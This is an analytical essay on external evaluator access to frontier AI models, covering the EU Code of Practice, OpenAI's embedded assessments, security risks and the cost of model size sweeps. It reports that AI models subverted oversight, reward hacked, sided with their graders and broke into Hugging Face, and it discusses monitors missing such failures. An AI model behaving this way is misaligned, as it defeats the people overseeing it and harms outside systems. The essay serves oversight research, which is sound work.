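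The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, and companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. They match their access levels AL1 to AL3 to these three standards, but this matching is their interpretation and not part of the Code.

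Because the definition refers to best practice, the requirement can become stricter as companies share more. If several developers routinely gave evaluators checkpoints, a company that refused would find it harder to argue that it provides appropriate access. Researchers therefore have a reason to care about voluntary pilots, even small ones.

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

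- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chain of thought
- the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists

A signatory can skip the last of these if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed. The signatory sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and can provide access through an interface, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. The Code protects publication better than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy, which normally can't delay findings by more than 30 business days.

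These rules would let an evaluator compare a model with and without most of its safety training. They don't mention intermediate checkpoints or smaller models from the same recipe. The AI Act's testing duties also apply only to models that pose systemic risk, which is presumed only above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. In a sweep of six models spaced evenly on a log scale from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations, four would fall below that threshold. Regulators could demand good access to the flagship and still have no clear right to most of the models needed to measure how safety changes with scale.

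### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic was the first to say that it would embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that Altman offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops, with the right to publish what they found.

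Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess models still in training. It named no partners and set no terms, saying only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. The company was then in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which had both investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The same day, OpenAI explained what it wanted assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas, starting with the company's safety cases. In a safety case, OpenAI sets out specific claims about a model, the evidence for them and the remaining risks, and argues that it is managing those risks adequately. Assessors would check the evidence, whether staff had kept to the conditions, and whether training rewarded deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions. OpenAI proposed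 grey-box access for testing the safeguards against misuse. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

The question about training is close to what many trend researchers want to know. But a safety case concerns a particular model or activity, so an assessor could answer the question without learning how the same training would affect a model ten times larger.

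### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

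Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that align or control them. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of how staff intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining questions.

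This is much of what Apollo asked for in July, when it proposed comparing two neighbouring checkpoints. Whether Apollo can make that comparison depends largely on which checkpoints and data OpenAI selects.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample relevant checkpoints and read the monitoring records and the model's attempts at tasks during training and testing. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run and the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring systems.

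Of the four agreements, METR's is most similar to the earlier studies of o3. METR could track a behaviour across checkpoints and then search the training record for attempts in which the same behaviour earned reward. OpenAI chose this run for its size, whereas o3 was chosen because someone had already noticed a problem. But the results would cover only one run of one large model.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, has a narrower task. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read the models' full chains of thought. They can also see selected internal tests, safety-case documents and many transcripts from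 earlier training and testing. They will also try some of Transluce's own tests on the models.

This work could help trend research indirectly, because Transluce could find faults in the tests before anyone uses compute to run them across a sweep. A trend across model sizes is of little use if the test doesn't measure deception well, or if larger models recognise the test more easily. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

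Goodfire, which develops methods for examining models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

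### Security, redaction and disputes

The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplies Transluce with devices, workspace and computing power, and must approve each Transluce staff member after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

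Assessors can ask for more access as they go, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could then tell whether the assessors overlooked a question or could not investigate it.

Apollo's rules on conversations with staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

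Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule can prevent a casual remark from appearing as established fact, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories, such as why they restarted a training run.

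OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce likewise controls the content of its report, though intellectual property and other non-public information can be redacted. Transluce will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

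These terms are better than the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's written approval for every publication. But they fall short of the full editorial control that AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked for in September. "Non-public information" is also a broad category. A deception rate measured at an early checkpoint is non-public until someone publishes it, so OpenAI's interpretation of the phrase could determine whether a trend appears in the report.

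Transluce's agreement poses a more direct obstacle because it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff may see how the newest model behaves but can't add it to a public chart. Anthropic allowed METR to publish capability scores for unreleased models, so a company can disclose such measurements without releasing the models.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the board of the foundation behind the company. Transluce's strongest protection is probably its right to tell the public what it was not allowed to do.

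### The dispute over employee-like access

NPR found many AI safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps assessors find things they would not have known to look for.

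Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked the programme to commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned the pledge. He hopes the company will use the pilot as a step towards that stronger pledge.

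OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

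The industry has no agreed standard, but OpenAI had proposals to draw on, including those that AI Evaluator Forum and Charnock, Williams and colleagues had published in September. OpenAI could reasonably start with something smaller, but the result is harder to reconcile with the phrase "employee-like access", since an employee would normally have more freedom to talk to colleagues.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Apollo complained OpenAI had narrowed the assessment so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits might prevent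 a definitive result.

If Meinke's description is accurate, the restriction is a serious problem for an audit, because a model might learn to subvert oversight in a part of training that Apollo can't examine. It would also limit research on when behaviours begin and end, such as Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of o3, because a behaviour could begin before the part Apollo sees or disappear after it.

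Even if OpenAI kept Altman's promise in full, assessors could study a size sweep only if the company already had a suitable one or agreed to train one.

### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic named an embedded evaluator before OpenAI did. Constantin reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In January, Accenture bought Faculty, the London company leading the evaluation work.

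The evaluator therefore has a large financial interest in its relationship with the company it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged this in the announcement, saying the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but neither source existed yet. Constantin contrasts this with Europe's product certification system, where the certifying body has no commercial stake in what it assesses. METR and Transluce avoid the problem by refusing payment, though both still depend on developers for access.

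METR's eleven-week study of AI research at Anthropic shows that the company will let outsiders examine sensitive records, though it may redact much of what they find. The study doesn't show whether Anthropic would give outsiders checkpoints for research on deception or reward-seeking.

### How statistics offices share confidential data

Organisations outside the AI industry have long let outside researchers analyse data that can't leave their premises. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries that AI developers could copy, such as on-site document rooms, personnel checks, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. National statistics offices combine many of these safeguards in permanent research services.

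In Britain, the Office for National Statistics runs the Secure Research Service, which holds detailed records about people and businesses. Its rules follow a framework called the Five Safes: safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. A researcher takes a course and passes a test to become accredited, then submits a project for approval. The office removes names and other direct identifiers from the data. The researcher analyses the data in a secure room or over an approved connection and can't copy anything out. Staff check every table and chart before releasing it, to make sure nobody could use it to identify a person or business.

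The US Census Bureau and other federal agencies run a similar network of research data centres, many of them at universities. Researchers there take an oath of confidentiality and face fines or prison if they break it.

Like these services, OpenAI's embedded programme approves the people, defines the project, provides the equipment and checks the results before publication. The main difference is that OpenAI has a great deal at stake in whether Apollo finds that OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. A statistics office seldom has much at stake in an economist's findings, such as whether a training scheme raised wages.

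A statistics office also withholds results for a narrower reason, which is to protect people's private information, and researchers know most of the rules before they start. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which leaves more room for argument at the end. OpenAI and the assessors could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance which numbers the assessors may publish.

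A report on a size sweep of six models would need to include only six rates of false reports, five compute ratios, the number of tasks and a description of the test.

Statistics offices also make results easier to check, because another accredited researcher can apply to use the same records and repeat the analysis, sometimes years later. With embedded assessments, OpenAI would have to negotiate a new agreement with each organisation. A developer could instead keep a fixed set of small and large models in a secure facility, publish the conditions for using them and let any approved group run a test. This would cost more than a statistical database because every test on a large model uses expensive chips, but many safety tests need only a few thousand short answers.

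This arrangement would work less well for audits. A statistician usually knows which dataset to request, but an auditor may need to follow an unexpected clue from a transcript to a training record and then to an employee. A secure research service for a size sweep could therefore run alongside embedded assessors and serve different people.

### What the arrangements allow researchers to compare

Nearly all the arrangements were set up to assess a particular model, training run or company. The table shows which comparisons each makes possible.

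| Arrangement | What outsiders can use | What they assess | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 research access, 2023 | Base model, fine-tuning | GPT-4 | Different training of one model |
| GPT-4o red teaming, 2024 | Snapshots from several stages | Risks of GPT-4o | Stages of one model's development |
| GPT-5 launch tests, 2025 | Early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards | Risks of GPT-5 | With and without safeguards |
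| UK and US institutes, since 2024 | Models before and after release | Each new model | Successive generations |
| EU Code, models on the market | Released model, chain of thought, version with fewest safeguards | Risks of that model | With and without most safeguards |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Best internal models, private information | Risks at each company | Companies, and generations if repeated |
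| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal records and scores, no unreleased models | Speed of AI research | Successive generations |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | Whether models subvert oversight | Parts of one model's training |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Checkpoints and records of one run | Misaligned behaviour in that run | Stages of one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | A handful of models, internal tests | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Released models only, in public |
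| Goodfire at OpenAI, 2026 | Models' internal workings | Training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own use |

None of these arrangements provides a controlled size sweep. Apollo's agreement could most easily be extended to include one, because it already covers selected unreleased models and sets rules for security and redaction. OpenAI could add three or four small models trained with the flagship's recipe, provided it also gave them comparable post-training and let Apollo publish the measured rates.

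## Commercial and security objections

A developer that shared small models and checkpoints would run risks that don't arise when outsiders test one released product. Rivals could learn about its methods, thieves would have more to steal, and models without safety training would answer dangerous requests. The developer might also have to train some of the models just for this research. How serious each objection is depends largely on what outsiders receive and how they use it.

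### What a rival could learn from a size sweep

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Companies still reason this way. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report to avoid helping other developers, and OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that publishing a loss curve would show competitors where the company stood.

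A size sweep can reveal more than a single score because it shows how efficiently a recipe turns compute into capability. Suppose a company publishes the pretraining loss and training compute of each model in its sweep, and a rival measures its own models on the same text. If the company's recipe reaches a loss of 0.85 with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the rival's needs 10²⁵, the rival learns that a recipe five times as efficient as its own exists.

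A rival can also find out whether the gap between its models and the company's grows with scale. If the company's loss falls by 0.06 for each tenfold increase in compute, its next model will reach a loss of 0.79 with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rival's loss falls by only 0.05, the rival would need about eight times as much compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, to match that model. Parameter counts would also let a rival estimate how far the company could cut its prices, because the cost of running a model depends largely on how many parameters it uses per token.

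The rival would not learn which data or design choices made the recipe efficient. But a research team that knows a fivefold saving is possible has a good reason to keep looking for it.

The objection is sound when a company publishes loss or capability scores against absolute compute. It is much weaker for a study of false reports, which needs to publish only each model's rate and the ratios between the models' compute. A rival can't calculate efficiency from those numbers, because a low rate of false reports doesn't mean a model is capable. Researchers would still want some capability scores, since a small model may make few false reports only because it fails in more obvious ways. They could see those scores in confidence and publish only whether allowing for capability changed the slope of the rate against compute.

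OpenAI has already published a size sweep while keeping sensitive details private. Its GPT-4 report, which withheld the model's size, includes a chart of loss for GPT-4 and a series of smaller models trained with the same methods. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The chart gives each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the trend but not the absolute amounts.

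### What checkpoints reveal about the training schedule

Checkpoints could help a rival reconstruct how a developer organised a training run. Suppose loss on code falls slowly for the first 70% of pretraining and then drops sharply. If loss on ordinary prose drops at the same time, the developer probably began lowering the learning rate. If only the loss on code drops, the developer probably added more code to the data, much as the K2 Team changed its data mix partway through training. A rival would otherwise have to do its own trial runs to find good timings for these changes.

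Reinforcement-learning checkpoints are sensitive for a similar reason. The point where a skill begins to improve suggests when the developer introduced environments for it, and the point where improvement stalls suggests how much of that training is worth buying. A rival that obtained the weights could also roughly estimate the learning rate by measuring how far they moved between checkpoints.

Most of this information depends on having many checkpoints with precise labels. Højmark and colleagues reported their main results for "early" and "late" checkpoints of o3, which was enough to show that the model increasingly sided with its grader. A developer could offer five or six checkpoints, label them only by their order or approximate share of the run, and restrict testing to safety behaviours. Researchers could still find out roughly when a behaviour appeared, but to find out why, they would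 need to examine the data used between two checkpoints, which a developer has much stronger reasons to keep in-house.

### Stolen weights and copied outputs

Security is a separate concern from what a company chooses to publish, because people can steal or leak material that they were only supposed to study. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the problem, including staff from frontier developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven risks of giving outsiders access to closed models:

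- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer trained it
- manipulation of the model itself
- bypassing of its safety controls
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that stays open after the agreed period

They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table gives some of the ratings most relevant to checkpoints and sweeps.

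| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading output | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

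The ratings give some support to the commercial objection. Hurel and colleagues rate test results as a medium risk for reconstruction because they show what a model can do and where the developer is heading. They rate training data higher because it can reveal the whole method. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and prompting and test results among the least risky.

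The ratings are described as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which would have to manage such access itself, supported the project. The ratings also don't distinguish between models, so prompting a tiny trial model gets the same rating as prompting a flagship, although a thief would gain far less from the trial model.

Meta's LLaMA is the clearest case of a leak through outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved researchers, and someone then published the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against sending researchers the files, but much weaker evidence against structured access, in which the weights stay with the developer.

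Other cases in the framework did not involve evaluators. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of its models, but any such copying went through OpenAI's ordinary commercial interface. The US Justice Department charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. These cases show that developers already face these threats from customers and staff. Hurel and colleagues warn that companies disclose few incidents, so the short public record doesn't prove that evaluators are safe.

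The risk that a rival could copy a model by training on its outputs is also small for a typical sweep. Running a thousand tasks on each of six models produces 6,000 answers, five-sixths of them from models weaker than the flagship. A rival would learn more by paying to use the released flagship. Full chains of thought are an exception, because companies often hide them from customers and a rival could use them to train its own model to reason. The developer could let researchers read them on site, or run the scoring program itself.

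Small models' weights need more protection than their modest abilities suggest. A model trained with a thousandth of the flagship's compute may be useless as a product, but anyone with its weights could inspect its architecture, much of which the flagship probably shares. The proposal by Upadhyay and colleagues to let anyone download a small analog has this drawback. Prompting the same model through a controlled interface would expose much less.

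For the remaining risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend measures that are common elsewhere in computer security:

- **Against theft**, the developer keeps weights in a secure enclave (hardware that isolates them from the rest of the system) and prevents anyone from exporting files. It logs and reviews sessions, and the two sides agree on when to destroy data.
- **Against reconstruction**, the developer limits each evaluator to the access the test requires, looks for suspicious patterns of queries and forbids collecting outputs to train another model.
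- **Against misuse of accounts**, evaluators use hardware security keys, and their access expires automatically.

Most of these measures would suit a size sweep, because a fixed set of tests needs only narrow access for a short time. Højmark and colleagues' method depends on fine-tuning, which is harder to secure. The framework rates manipulation as a high risk when outsiders can change weights, but its table of safeguards has no separate entry for it. A developer could restrict fine-tuning to isolated copies and delete them afterwards, so that no change could reach a product.

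The first recommendation in the framework's summary for RUSI is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

### Misuse of models without safety training

Helpful-only models seldom refuse requests, which makes them useful to both researchers and criminals. Hurel and colleagues cite WormGPT, a tool launched in 2023 for phishing and writing malware. Its creator claimed to have built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on malicious data. The case is evidence of demand for models without safeguards, but it also shows that a criminal didn't need a developer's private models to build one.

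Most models in a sweep would be weaker than open-weight models that anyone can already download and fine-tune, so unguarded versions of them would add little danger. But open-weight models are still months behind the closed frontier, so a helpful-only version of a new flagship could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

A study of honesty doesn't need the version without safety training to answer questions about pathogens or break into computers, so the developer could leave separate filters in place for those subjects. The developer would have to report which requests the filters blocked, so that researchers could remove those tasks from the results at every size and compare all the models on the same test. Otherwise the results would have the same fault as the test of Fable 5.1, in which an older model answered most of the requests. Losing the blocked tasks would matter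 more for studies of cyberattacks or biology, which would have to take place on site.

An unguarded model can also cause harm without a malicious user. A tester who gives it tools and an internet connection could cause a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. Hurel and colleagues mention model misbehaviour as a separate category but concentrate on human attackers and mistakes. Their safeguards should therefore also require agent tests to run on machines that cannot reach outside systems.

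### What a sweep would cost

The cost of a sweep depends mainly on how close its second-largest model is to the flagship. If each model uses r times the compute of the next smaller one, then for a flagship with compute C, all the smaller models together use less than

C/r + C/r² + C/r³ + … = C/(r − 1)

With tenfold steps in compute between models, the smaller models together use about 11% of the flagship's compute, and with fourfold steps they use a third. The evenly spaced six-model sweep in the earlier calculation has almost exactly fourfold steps, but other choices of model size need much less compute and are nearly as precise.

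| Models | Extra pretraining compute, as a share of the flagship's | Extra reinforcement learning, as a share of the flagship's | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship and five smaller models in fourfold steps | 34% | 97% | 1.2 |
| Flagship and three smaller models in tenfold steps | 11% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Flagship and four models with 1/32, 1/100, 1/320 and 1/1,000 of its compute | 5% | 37% | 1.3 |
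| Flagship and one model with 1/1,000 of its compute | 0.1% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Six small models in fourfold steps, the largest with 1/100 of the flagship's compute | 1.3% | 20% | 1.2 |

The standard errors assume 3 points of noise per model, as before. If a flagship cost $500 million to pretrain, an illustrative figure, the first sweep would add about $170 million and the third about $23 million. A pair of models would be even cheaper, but researchers could not use it to detect a bend in the trend or estimate the noise in the scores. The six small models would allow both, but researchers would have to extrapolate a hundredfold to reach the flagship, and the smallest might be too weak to do the tasks.

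Reinforcement learning takes a larger share because the calculation assumes that every model trains on the same number of tokens in this stage, which a clean comparison requires. The compute needed for this training depends on a model's parameter count. In pretraining, developers usually increase parameters and data together, so a model with a hundredth of the pretraining compute may still have about a tenth of the parameters.

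A developer could reduce this extra reinforcement learning by giving each small model only a tenth of the flagship's amount and comparing it with the flagship's checkpoint from the same point. For the three small models in tenfold steps, the extra reinforcement learning would fall from 45% of the flagship's to 4.5%. The comparison would miss any behaviour that appeared later in training.

These are the costs of training a whole sweep from scratch, but developers have usually trained some smaller models already. OpenAI used small models to predict GPT-4's loss, and the K2 Team used them to choose the learning rate for its own model. If a developer has kept such models and they share the flagship's recipe, it only needs to post-train and test them. But many trial models were trained with recipes that the developer later changed, so it might still have to train a few new ones.

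Compute is also scarce. Training the smaller models on the flagship's cluster would use an extra 11% of compute and add ten days to a 90-day run. For a company racing to release a product, that delay would matter more than the expense. The company could instead train the smaller models on older chips, or after the release.

Staff time is harder to estimate. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard and both sides responsible for most procedures and contracts. Engineers would also have to keep old models working with current software. Much of this effort is the same for one study as for ten, which favours a permanent facility over a new agreement with every research group.

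### Whether access would distort the research

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may be less likely to be invited back, as METR has acknowledged, even if it accepts no payment. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation may also choose questions the company will find comfortable. Outsiders can seldom detect this because they don't know which questions the evaluator decided against. Even so, METR and Apollo Research have both published criticism of companies they rely on.

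Career moves also create ties between companies and outside evaluators. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before they joined OpenAI. Such hires bring a company people who understand outside testing, but an evaluator who might want a job there has another reason to avoid offending it.

Access also favours the groups that already have it, because their papers report results nobody else can obtain, which helps them raise money and be invited again. Security rules can increase this advantage. Hurel and colleagues suggest assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, and an established organisation can pass such a check more easily than two graduate students. Hurel and colleagues also cite a warning by Kembery and colleagues that overly strict access policies could concentrate power and stifle critical research.

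A trend study is easier to protect from these pressures than an audit. Researchers can publish the test, the list of models and the method of analysis before anyone runs the test, and the developer can agree in advance to release the result whatever it is. Readers could then easily spot a softened conclusion by comparing it with the published slope. Someone other than the developer could choose the research groups, and at least two groups could analyse the same scores. Independence matters more in an audit because the auditor can't settle the analysis in advance.

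### The dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on outside cooperation can be unclear even for a developer's own staff, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. In October 2026, the company dismissed three members of its safety team, Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

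OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers but did not disclose details. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

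Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work went on. They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

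The other two described different circumstances. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her concerned an executive's email, which she could read because she had once helped with recruiting. The letter says she had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

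Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence and the letter gives only the researchers' side. A company is entitled to discipline staff who disclose secrets without permission, even to an evaluator it invited in. But if the written rules were as unsettled as the letter claims, staff could not easily have known what was allowed. Describing the three as people who shared secrets with METR is also too simple, because Wang's account does not involve METR and Balesni's mainly concerns other companies.

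Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, and it announced a new agreement with METR in November. It is harder to judge whether the dismissals led to narrower access. Apollo's assessment was narrower than Apollo had wanted, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

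The letter also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Trend research would be easier to conduct under such rules than an investigation is. If the two sides agree beforehand which scores and compute ratios researchers will receive, no employee has to decide during a conversation what is confidential.

### Ways of sharing that keep the slope

A developer exposes the least by running a test that outsiders wrote and returning the scores. Researchers can still calculate the trend across checkpoints or model sizes, but they can't follow up on unexpected results and have to trust the developer to run the test properly.

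Outside researchers could partly check the developer's results by having it include the released flagship in its tests, then running the same test on that model themselves under the same settings. With a thousand tasks and a true rate of 10%, the two results would usually differ by no more than about 2.6 percentage points by chance, so a larger difference would need an explanation. The developer could also return a random sample of transcripts to help researchers find scoring errors.

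On-site work preserves much more of the research value, because researchers can read full transcripts, change a test that isn't working and examine a model's internals while the weights stay in the building. It is slower and limited to a few people, so it makes most sense for work that involves fine-tuning, helpful-only versions of flagship models or training data.

Offering only smaller models protects the flagship but makes the estimated slope less precise. If a developer left out the two largest of six evenly spaced models, the slope's standard error would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. Offering a complete sweep from an older recipe avoids this loss of precision, but the slope may not hold for the current recipe. A year-old sweep would still be valuable for testing whether results from small models can predict a larger model's behaviour, because the larger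 model already exists.

Results from checkpoints and size sweeps show the same trend even if developers release them late. OpenAI had already released newer models by the time the o3 studies came out. A rival would gain less from an old training schedule than from a current one, though an efficient method can stay valuable for longer than the model that used it. Delayed results do little to help decide whether to release the next model, so developers could share results with an embedded assessor or regulator immediately and with the public later.

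Finally, a developer can hide its absolute compute by rescaling the axis. Some ways of doing this preserve the slope and others don't. Take the earlier example in which false reports rise from 4% to 7% to 10% over two tenfold increases in compute:

| What the developer publishes about size | Small model (4%) | Medium model (7%) | Large model (10%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute compute | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3 points |
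| Compute relative to the largest model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 points |
| Parameters relative to the largest model | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 6 points, but per tenfold increase in parameters |
| Order of size | Smallest | Middle | Largest | Direction only |

Dividing every compute figure by the same number is harmless because the slope depends on logarithms:

log₁₀(k × C) = log₁₀(k) + log₁₀(C)

Every point moves sideways by the same distance, log₁₀(k), so the gaps between them stay the same. Relative parameter counts are riskier because readers could mistake them for compute. In the example, parameters grow with the square root of compute, so that mistake would make the behaviour seem to grow twice as fast as it did. A reader who knew only the order of the models couldn't tell a tenfold step from a twofold one, or a straight trend from a curved one.

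Some changes to the scores are harmless too. Rounding each rate to the nearest 5 points would raise the six-model sweep's standard error only from about 1.2 to 1.3, though it would hide changes in behaviours that are rare at every size. Reporting the difference between each model's rate and the flagship's would leave the slope unchanged. Reporting only whether each rate is below 15% would make the slope impossible to estimate, because all three models in the example are below 15%.

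Blurring the compute figures is worse than rounding the scores. If the developer multiplied or divided each model's compute by a different random factor, typically about three, the slope estimated from the six-model sweep would shrink by roughly a sixth on average. Testing more tasks would not correct this.

A rival that can estimate the flagship's compute from chip purchases or power use can convert every other figure on a rescaled axis to actual compute. The developer could prevent this by leaving the flagship out and measuring compute relative to an unnamed small model. That precaution might be worth the loss of the largest model on a chart of loss or capability, but it is hardly worth it on a chart of false reports, where the rival would learn nothing about efficiency even if it knew the compute figures.

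The safest useful arrangement therefore differs from one artefact to another:

| Artefact | Main risk | Safeguard | Research value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scores from a size sweep | Unwelcome findings, little technical exposure | Developer runs agreed tests and publishes relative compute | Slope and bends, but no follow-up questions |
| Loss or capability scores from a sweep | Rivals learn how efficient the recipe is | Relative compute, delay, flagship left out if necessary | Slope, but not absolute efficiency |
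| Prompting of small models | Capability mapping, copying of outputs | Query limits, logs, automatic expiry of access | Slope and follow-up tests |
| Weights of small models | Exposure of the architecture | On-site use with no export of files | Nearly everything, including study of internals |
| Pretraining checkpoints | Exposure of the schedule and data changes | A few checkpoints with approximate labels | Rough timing of a behaviour |
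| Reinforcement-learning checkpoints | Exposure of training methods and their gains | Developer runs tests, or on-site fine-tuning of isolated copies | Timing, and some evidence about causes |
| Helpful-only flagship | Help with attacks, harmful actions by the model | On-site use, subject filters, no internet access | Effect of safety training on unfiltered subjects |
| Training data and environments | Reconstruction of the recipe | On-site reading of the data between two chosen checkpoints | Evidence about the cause of one change |
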